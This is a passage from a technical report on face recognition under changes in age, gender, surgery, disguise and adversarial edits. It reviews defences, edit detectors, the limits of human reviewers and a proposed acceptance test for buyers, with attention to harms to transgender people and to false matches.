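Most transgender people whose photos fail to match are not trying to evade identification. They may be travellers using an old passport photo or customers completing a bank's identity check, and a failed match means a delay, a locked account or having to explain their medical history to a stranger. A police search for a missing person may fail if the family has only a photo from before transition. If the software returns somebody else, as Excire usually did, an investigator may investigate the wrong person.

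The ISO/IEC measures for concealment count attempts to avoid recognition, so they don't apply to people whose appearance has changed for other reasons. A tester should count their failed matches in the ordinary false non-match or false negative identification rate, with a separate row for people who have transitioned. A system that treats a mismatch in apparent gender as a sign of fraud would make things worse for them, because they would be accused of fraud when a match failed.

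### Surgery and worn disguises

Cosmetic surgery changes the face but usually not its apparent gender. The periocular survey reports an experiment on 1,800 photos taken before and after plastic surgery, in which the commercial matcher VeriLook reached a rank-1 accuracy of 73.9% and PittPatt 81.4%. Combining the two gave 85.3%, and adding the eye region raised this to 87.4%. PittPatt did more than twice as well across surgery as across hormone therapy, but much of that difference could be because the surgery images were still photos and the hormone therapy images came from YouTube videos.

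Worn disguises allow a closer comparison with edits. Gibson and Smith found that stick-on moustaches barely affected a commercial matcher, even on women. Ramesh and colleagues digitally added moustaches to white women, which had just as little effect on Rekognition but a larger one on Face++. The edits therefore predicted the effect of the physical disguise well on only one of the two services, and the physical disguise was tested on a third matcher. A better test would run both kinds of photo through the same matcher.

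A tester could use stage makeup to run the same check on ageing edits. The tester would photograph a volunteer with and without painted wrinkles on the same day, with the same camera and lighting, then edit the bare-faced photo to look equally old. If the makeup and the edit lower the score by similar amounts, the edit is a fair substitute for that disguise, though it may still be a poor one for real ageing, because paint doesn't thin the lips or loosen the skin along the jaw.

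### When synthetic results carry over

*Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (Geradts, 2026) is the most thorough recent comparison of synthetic and real faces. It addresses a different problem, whether a given score is equally strong evidence for every ancestry group, but its method is useful here. Geradts generated 4,991 synthetic people from 18 ancestry groups and tested one commercial and seven open-source matchers on them.

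Forensic examiners express that strength as a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1,000 means the score is 1,000 times more probable if the photos show the same person than if they show different people. Geradts converted scores to ratios with one formula for everybody and found that the formula overstated the evidence for some groups and understated it for others. The table shows the gap between the two extremes as a multiple for open-source matchers.

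| Faces | Gap between the extreme groups |
|---|---|
| Synthetic, main generator | 5 to 9 times |
| Synthetic, second generator | 2 to 3 times |
| Real, BFW collection | 6 to 15 times |
| Real, RFW collection | about 2 times |

In both collections of real photos, the formula overstated the evidence for Indian faces and understated it for white ones, as it had for generated faces, but the results for Asian faces differed between the two collections. The size of the error depended on the generator and the photos, partly because the main generator made people in some groups too alike. Geradts had to discard 70% of the West African candidates as near-duplicates, compared with 26% of the Northern European ones.

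Geradts concludes that a synthetic test should always include at least one set of real faces and a second generator. For ageing edits, that means adding a second editor and pairs of real photos that show the same person a known number of years apart. If three products rank in the same order on the images from both editors and on the real photos, a buyer can reasonably use the edits to choose among them, but the expected miss rate should come from the real photos.

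Researchers have rarely checked gender edits against real photos, because few consented photos of transition exist. Results from edited photos apply only to those photos and should not be taken as the miss rate for transgender people.

Geradts's study can't settle either question. It mainly measured false matches and the strength of evidence across groups. Its synthetic people hardly aged, so the same-person scores looked better than they would in casework.

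### What an edit leaves out

A digital edit changes one photo. Ageing and hormones change soft tissue, and surgery or growth can also change bone, so the new shape appears in every later photo and from every angle. If a tester edits a frontal portrait and a three-quarter view separately, the software may draw two different jaws, and the photos could then fail to match because of an inconsistency that a real face wouldn't have. Software that mostly repaints the skin leaves the proportions of the face intact, so a test using it could underestimate the effect of a change that reshapes the face. Kumar and colleagues describe hormone therapy as altering both shape and texture, but they didn't know whether the people in their data had also had surgery.

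Most edits also start from a good portrait, while police often search with poor images. In *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025) used ArcFace to search a gallery of 167 synthetic faces. It missed more matches as the search images were degraded, especially with blur and low resolution. In the BEZ study, tilting one participant's head up or down also pushed some of a commercial matcher's scores below its threshold, even when the comparison was a frontal photo from the same session.

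Geradts's results show that the camera can have a large effect on matching. He used an image editor to place his synthetic people in everyday scenes, then degraded the pictures to simulate security-camera stills and video. With the threshold reset to give an FMR of 0.1% in each condition, the commercial matcher missed 13.2% of same-person pairs in the clean scenes, 17.1% in the stills and 44.0% in the video. At its default setting, the software also failed to find a face in 22% of the images, mostly those with small faces. Changing one setting reduced this to 3.3%.

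The effects of a demographic edit and camera degradation may not be additive. Blur could weaken the edit by hiding the added wrinkles, or strengthen it by removing the few details that still identified the person. A tester can check this by applying the same blur and compression to the original, reconstructed and edited probes and seeing whether the gap between their results grows or shrinks.

Digital edits differ most from real changes of appearance when a system uses a liveness check, which tests whether a real person is in front of the camera. A person who has aged or transitioned should pass, but someone holding up an edited portrait may fail, however well the portrait would have matched. The rate at which a system fails to match uploaded edited photos therefore applies to a police search of a downloaded photo, which involves no liveness check, but it can't be used to predict how often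 the same edit would succeed at a staffed passport gate.

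## Making a system more resistant

The age and gender edits in the earlier sections used no information about how the matcher would score the edited face. An attacker with a copy of the matcher can try many small changes and keep the ones that lower the score. These edits are a harder test of any defence, because a matcher that withstands the earlier ones may still fail against them.

### Edits guided by match scores

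The first attacks of this type were designed for impersonation. *SemanticAdv* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) changed one attribute at a time, such as hair colour, and searched for a blend of the original and edited pictures that a matcher would identify as a chosen other person. *Adv-Attribute* (Jia, Yin and colleagues, 2022) changed several attributes together, picking the one that helped most at each step. Researchers call these semantic adversarial attacks because they change features that a viewer could name, such as a beard, instead of adding noise to the pixels.

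BoundStyle, an attack that Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *STYLEAT*, developed, is designed for evasion. It first finds the latent code l from which an image generator can reproduce the photo. It then looks for a small change to the code, δ, that makes this similarity as low as possible:

sim(F(G(l + δ)), F(x)), with ‖δ‖ ≤ β

Here G turns a code into a picture, F turns a picture into an embedding, x is the enrolled photo and β is the largest change allowed. A blind age edit moves every face in the same direction through the latent space, whereas BoundStyle uses the matcher to find the most damaging direction for each face.

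BoundStyle often changes a person's apparent age, although its instructions don't mention age. Shapira and colleagues sorted the changes into their main patterns. The largest made people look older, with thinner hair and more beard, and another made them look younger. The rest altered the lighting and nose, the angle of the head, and the width of the face. These labels are rough, since the researchers based each one on the five faces that best fitted the pattern. None of the patterns was clearly a change of gender.

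BoundStyle needs the matcher's network weights, which commercial vendors keep secret. Secrecy gives only limited protection, because edits designed for one open-source matcher usually worked almost as well against the others in the study.

The researchers also asked 181 volunteers whether pairs of photos showed the same person. The table compares their answers with the output of an undefended ResNet matcher, averaged over the study's two photo collections.

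| Largest change allowed (β) | Pairs the matcher accepted | Pairs people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 99% | about 85% |
| 1 | 90% | 65% |
| 1.5 | 79% | 57% |
| 2 | 66% | 48% |
| 3 | 37% | 33% |

At every strength, people rejected more of the edited faces than the matcher did. At the strongest setting, which Shapira and colleagues describe as a stress test, people said the photos showed different people two-thirds of the time, so the matcher's 37% is weak evidence of a fault. The results at strengths 1 and 1.5 are more useful, because people still accepted most of those pairs.

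The matcher would do worse in a real search than its column shows, because the study used a threshold that accepted 1% of pairs of different people as matches, and an automatic search would need a much stricter one.

### Training the matcher on edited faces

One possible defence is to include edited faces in the training data. When Yao and colleagues trained a matcher on synthetically aged faces, its recognition rate for photos taken 40 years apart was 3.33% higher than the baseline model's. They wanted to improve recognition after natural ageing and did not test the matcher against an attacker.

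StyleAT, the defence that Shapira and colleagues built on BoundStyle, attacks the matcher while training it. The training software takes two photos of one person and uses BoundStyle to edit one of them. It then finds the stranger in the current batch of photos who most resembles the edited face, and adjusts the network to reduce

max(0, sim(edited face, stranger) − sim(edited face, same person) + μ)

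where μ is a small margin. The result is zero once the edited face is closer to the person's other photo than to the stranger by at least that margin.

The software calculates this penalty for three versions of the photo and adds the results:

L = λ₁ L_clean + λ₂ L_edited + λ₃ L_noise

L_clean uses the unedited photo and preserves accuracy on ordinary pictures. L_edited uses the BoundStyle edit. L_noise adds faint pixel noise to the same edit, because an earlier attack called DiffPrivate combines visible edits with changes too faint to see. The three weights add up to 1. For the ResNet matcher, they were 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20.

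Running the full attack on every training photo would take too long, so StyleAT uses a faster version with 3 search steps instead of 30. The researchers trained two open-source matchers, ResNet and RepVGG, on 52,269 pairs of photos from the MS-Celeb-1M dataset. Each training run took about four days on eight graphics processors. They tested the trained matchers on 216 pairs from LFW and 156 from VGG-Face, showing people who were not in the training data.

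The paper's introduction gives gains in accuracy under attack of up to 28.6% against BoundStyle and 46.3% against DiffPrivate. The detailed results have different maximums, which depend on what the attacker knows:

| Attack | Attacker has the defended matcher | Attacker has only the undefended version |
|---|---|---|
| BoundStyle | 15.3 points | 33.3 points |
| DiffPrivate | 20.9 points | 50.9 points |

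These gains are in percentage points. The 50.9, for example, is a rise from 38.0% to 88.9%. A buyer should give more weight to the smaller gains, because a determined attacker would adapt to the defence.

At strengths where people still accepted most of the faces, the gains against BoundStyle were even smaller, at 4 to 8 points with β = 1 and 8 to 10 points with β = 1.5. They could still matter in practice, since on LFW with β = 1.5, the ResNet matcher missed 16% of pairs before the training and 8% afterwards. On VGG-Face, however, the confidence intervals with and without the training overlapped at every strength.

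StyleAT hardly affected accuracy on clean photos. Accuracy rose slightly on LFW, and the worst result on VGG-Face was one extra miss in 156 pairs. But the undefended matchers already accepted nearly every clean pair at that lenient threshold, so the test could easily have missed a drop in accuracy that appears at stricter ones. The test also didn't measure whether the defended matchers confused edited faces with strangers more often, which is a natural risk of training a network to tolerate bigger changes.

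Shapira and colleagues tested no commercial system. A customer can't apply StyleAT to one, because retraining requires the network's weights, but a vendor could.

Vendors that claim their systems resist "adversarial" images should say which attacks they mean. Blurring and compressing photos, which removes pixel noise, improved accuracy by up to 31.5 points against DiffPrivate but by at most 6 against BoundStyle. DiffPure, which adds noise to a photo and then rebuilds it with a diffusion model, raised accuracy by up to 36.6 points against DiffPrivate but lowered it by up to 6 against BoundStyle. A product could therefore do well in a test with pixel noise and be no better at recognising an artificially aged face.

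### Detecting edited photos

Software that detects edits can warn an operator that the face in a photo may not look like the real person. If a search with a flagged photo finds nobody, the operator has less reason to conclude that the person isn't enrolled, and can look for another photo.

Shapira and colleagues point out that even a perfect detector of edits doesn't show whether the edited face belongs to the enrolled person. Many edits are also harmless. *Post-mortem to ante-mortem facial image comparison for deceased migrant identification* found alterations in 26% of 98 photos of missing people, mostly retouching and filters. Families and investigators who use such photos want a match despite the edits.

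If 1,000 uploaded photos include 250 with harmless edits and 10 with edits meant to evade identification, a perfect edit detector flags all 260, and only about 4% of those are attacks. Automatically rejecting every flagged photo would turn away 25 ordinary users for each attacker.

Real detectors often make mistakes, especially with an editor that is new to them. In *Seeing the Edit*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on photos of all kinds that Google's Nano Banana had changed in response to written instructions. They measured how often a detector rated a random edited photo as more likely to be edited than a random genuine one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and no existing detector exceeded 58%. Older detectors look for local traces such as a seam around a pasted object, but editors like Nano Banana redraw the whole picture.

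Further training on Nano Banana's edits raised three detectors' scores to between 98.7% and 100%. The researchers then compared edits of 390 photos by Nano Banana with edits by another program, Qwen-Image-Edit, that followed the same instructions. The detectors scored 93% to 100% on the Nano Banana edits and 41% to 70% on the Qwen edits. At their normal thresholds, they flagged between 2% and 43% of the Qwen edits.

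Nguyen and colleagues took edited pictures and restored the changed part from the original photo, leaving only the editor's redrawing of the rest. They also pasted the changed part into the untouched original. Both of the specially trained detectors they tested were better at spotting the pictures without the edit (82% and 98%) than those with it (72% and 92%). This suggests that the detectors had mainly learned to recognise Nano Banana's output, so they would probably flag a reconstruction control too.

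Detectors designed for faces also often do poorly on fakes made by methods they weren't trained on. *Scalable Face Security Vision Foundation Model for Deepfake, Diffusion, and Spoofing Detection* (2025) trained detectors on an early face-swapping method and tested them on pictures from 13 diffusion models. Most of the existing detectors did poorly, although the paper's own did much better. According to *A Dual-Branch CNN for Robust Detection of AI-Generated Facial Forgeries* (2025), some of the test pictures were made by changing attributes such as age, expression and gender, so this is one of the more relevant tests for a buyer.

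Even light skin smoothing can cause morph detectors to flag genuine photos. *Deceptive Beauty* (Concas, La Cava et al., 2025) applied a beauty filter to photos and tested two detectors for two-person morphs, both built on older neural networks. Before filtering, the detectors wrongly flagged 25% and 18% of genuine photos. With the mildest filter, they flagged 70% and 90%. The increase is too large to ignore, although the rates after filtering are all multiples of ten, which suggests that the test used very few genuine photos.

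The same filter affected deepfake detectors less predictably. At the strongest setting, one network's false alarm rate rose from 22% to 57%. The other network's false alarm rate fell from 30% to 25%, but the share of deepfakes it missed rose from 30% to 48%. Concas and colleagues suggest including filtered photos in the training data. A buyer should ask for the false alarm rate on filtered photos, since a vendor that tests only untouched portraits may report a much lower one.

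### What the operator can change

An organisation that can't retrain its matcher can still change how it collects and searches photos.

**Live capture.** Taking the photo on the premises prevents an applicant from submitting an edited file. It requires staff and equipment, and applicants have to travel, which is hardest for those who live far from an office. Capture through a phone app is cheaper, but the app has to prevent users from substituting a file for the camera's picture. Live capture can't help police who are searching with a photo from social media, and it doesn't stop makeup or disguises. It also gives people whose appearance has changed an up-to-date photo, which should reduce failed matches later.

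Enrolling several photos of each person could make a system more resistant, because an edited probe would have to avoid matching any of them. For example, a portrait taken at 25 could help identify a 45-year-old whose probe makes him look 25. It would do little if the edit made him look 70, and photos that all show the same apparent gender would help little against a gender edit.

Extra photos also give each search more chances to return the wrong person. If 1% of searches for people who aren't enrolled return somebody when the gallery holds one photo per person, up to about 3% might with three photos per person. Raising the threshold to bring the rate back to 1% would lose some of the benefit of the extra photos. Old photos can be sensitive, and someone who has transitioned may have good reason to want them removed.

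**Synthetically aged gallery photos.** An operator could synthetically age an old gallery photo and enrol the result alongside the original. In *TeLL-Me what you can't see*, Cavasin, Biasetton and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea, intended for photos of wanted and missing people, on 20 public figures whose appearance at two ages was known. They report that two matchers recognised the aged pictures in almost every case.

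However, no single threshold would have worked well for their published distances, where a lower number means a closer match. One pair of different people had a distance of 0.50, closer than at least eight correct pairs. Pictures generated partly from other synthetic pictures led to more false matches, and making people younger increased both kinds of error. The software also often lightened the skin of people from ethnic minorities and sometimes changed their features. An operator who enrols such pictures should label them as synthetic, keep the originals, and treat a match with one as a lead.

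Lowering the match threshold finds more edited faces but also returns more innocent people. For some edits, the gain is too small to justify the extra false matches. In the CounterFace tests, a much lower threshold on Rekognition recovered few of the women whose photos had been edited to add a beard.

Lowering the threshold would add more false matches for some groups than for others. One example is the algorithm in Grother's slides whose false match rate for young men depended on where they were born. If a man who isn't enrolled were searched against a gallery of 1,000 men from his own region, his chance of a false match would be about 4% in the region with the lowest rate and 48% in the one with the highest. A lower threshold that doubled both rates would raise these chances to 8% and 73%. The man from the second region would take on six times as much extra risk, although he edited nothing.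 In a police search, a false match could lead to a visit from an officer or an arrest.

**A system is more resistant if it doesn't filter by estimated age or gender.** Some operators might want to speed up a search by comparing the probe only with people of similar apparent age or the same apparent gender. A successful gender edit would then exclude the correct match before the matcher compared the faces. An edit could also defeat an age filter. When Sarridis and colleagues used a diffusion model to add beards to faces, the estimated age rose by 6.5 years on average, enough to push many people outside a range of five years either way.

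Removing a gender filter may add few false matches, since most occur between people of the same gender. In a gallery of 500 men and 500 women, with a false match rate of one in 100,000 within a gender and one in a million across genders, removing the filter would raise an unenrolled man's chance of a false match from 0.5% to 0.55%. Removing an age filter could add more false matches if the gallery contains many people of other ages who resemble the probe. The filters can also exclude people who have transitioned or who look old or young for their age.

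### What human reviewers can add

A human reviewer might notice that a photo is edited, or might recognise the right person among the candidates despite the edit. These are different skills, and most of the evidence is about noticing edits.

Nichols, Rathgeb and colleagues (2022), in *Psychophysical Evaluation of Human Performance in Detecting Digital Face Image Manipulations*, tested how well 227 participants could detect face swaps, two-person morphs and retouching, but not age or gender edits. When participants saw a genuine and a manipulated picture side by side, they picked the manipulated one 75% of the time. In a harder task, they saw an example of each and then judged a third picture. They were right 63% of the time and called 46% of the genuine pictures manipulated. Guessing would score 50% on both tasks. Experience made little difference, and specialised professionals scored slightly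 worse on both tasks than people with only basic experience.

They saw each picture for only six to eight seconds, but unlimited time may not help much. In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026), 153 people with no time limit correctly identified 64% of pictures that AI had partly redrawn and 72% of real ones.

Reviewers will probably notice fewer edits if they aren't looking for them. The eyewitness study *Does visual attention to diagnostic facial features predict eyewitness identification accuracy?* used altered faces in its line-ups, and only 19% of participants mentioned editing when asked whether they had noticed anything about the faces.

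Training people to spot fake faces can help a little. *What you see is not what you get anymore* describes earlier experiments in which people classified faces as real or AI-generated with 48% accuracy, and with 59% accuracy after learning about common flaws. The fake faces in those experiments were entirely synthetic rather than edited photos. Editing tools also improve quickly, so lessons about today's flaws may soon be out of date.

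Recognising the person may be harder still. Shapira and colleagues' volunteers accepted only 65% of same-person pairs with the weakest edits, fewer than the matcher did. If a search puts the correct match on a list of six candidates 93% of the time, and the reviewer recognises 65% of those matches, the process succeeds about 60% of the time, and human review causes more of the failures than the software does.

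Training should teach reviewers how to compare faces when apparent age or gender may be misleading. Otherwise, a reviewer who expects a 70-year-old woman could quickly reject the correct match because he is a man. However, reviewers who are willing to overlook age and gender may also wrongly accept more strangers as matches.

*Selecting police super-recognisers* describes a test, modelled on the work of passport officers, in which participants look for a person in a list of eight faces. The person is present in half of the trials. By using edited probe images in some trials, the operator can measure how often reviewers miss the right person and how often they pick a wrong one. The operator needs both rates, because a reviewer who always picks a face never misses anyone by answering "nobody" but is wrong whenever the person is absent.

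### An acceptance test for buyers

The buyer should run the test, or pay an independent laboratory to run it, using photos the vendor has never seen. A practical minimum is 400 consenting people with two ordinary photos each, one for the gallery and one to edit, plus 1,000 photos of people who aren't enrolled. The gallery should be as large as the one the buyer plans to use and have a similar mix of people.

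The tester edits the probes to look older, younger, more masculine and more feminine, at three strengths each. At least two editors should make the edits, including one released after the vendor finished training the matcher. The tester sets the threshold once, using unedited photos, then keeps it fixed. The report should contain these figures:

| Figure to report | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
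| FNIR for the original, reconstructed and sham-edited photos and for each edit, at an FPIR of 1% | How much harm comes from the change in age or gender |
| Share of mates in the first 1, 6 and 200 places | Whether a reviewer would still see the right person |
| FPIR for edited photos of people who aren't enrolled | Whether edits cause false matches with strangers |
| Both error rates for each demographic group | Who bears the misses and the false matches |
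| FNIR for real photos taken at least ten years apart | Whether the age edits are a fair guide to real ageing |
| Share of edited faces that human judges accept as the same person | Whether the matcher fails before people do |
| Share of attacks and of harmlessly filtered photos that the edit detector flags, for each editor | Whether the detector works on new editors without rejecting ordinary users |
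| Software version, threshold, gallery size and settings | Whether somebody else can repeat the test |

The buyer should also ask the vendor for the results of an attack guided by the matcher's own scores, since only the vendor has the network's weights. The vendor should run the attack on the version it sells, with any defence switched on, and report the results at strengths where people still recognise the face.

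Before the test, the buyer has to decide how large an effect is acceptable. One possible rule is that no edit accepted by most judges may raise FNIR by more than 10 percentage points over reconstruction, even at the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. If an edit loses 32 of the 400 people and recovers 8, the increase is 6 points and the interval ends at about 9, so the product passes. If it loses 40 and recovers 8, the increase is 8 points but the interval ends above 11, so the buyer either fails the product or pays for a larger test. With two editors making 12 edits each, an edit could fail by chance, so the buyer should use new people to retest any edit that narrowly fails.

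The contract should require a new test, with new photos and at least one recently released editor, before each matcher update goes into use.
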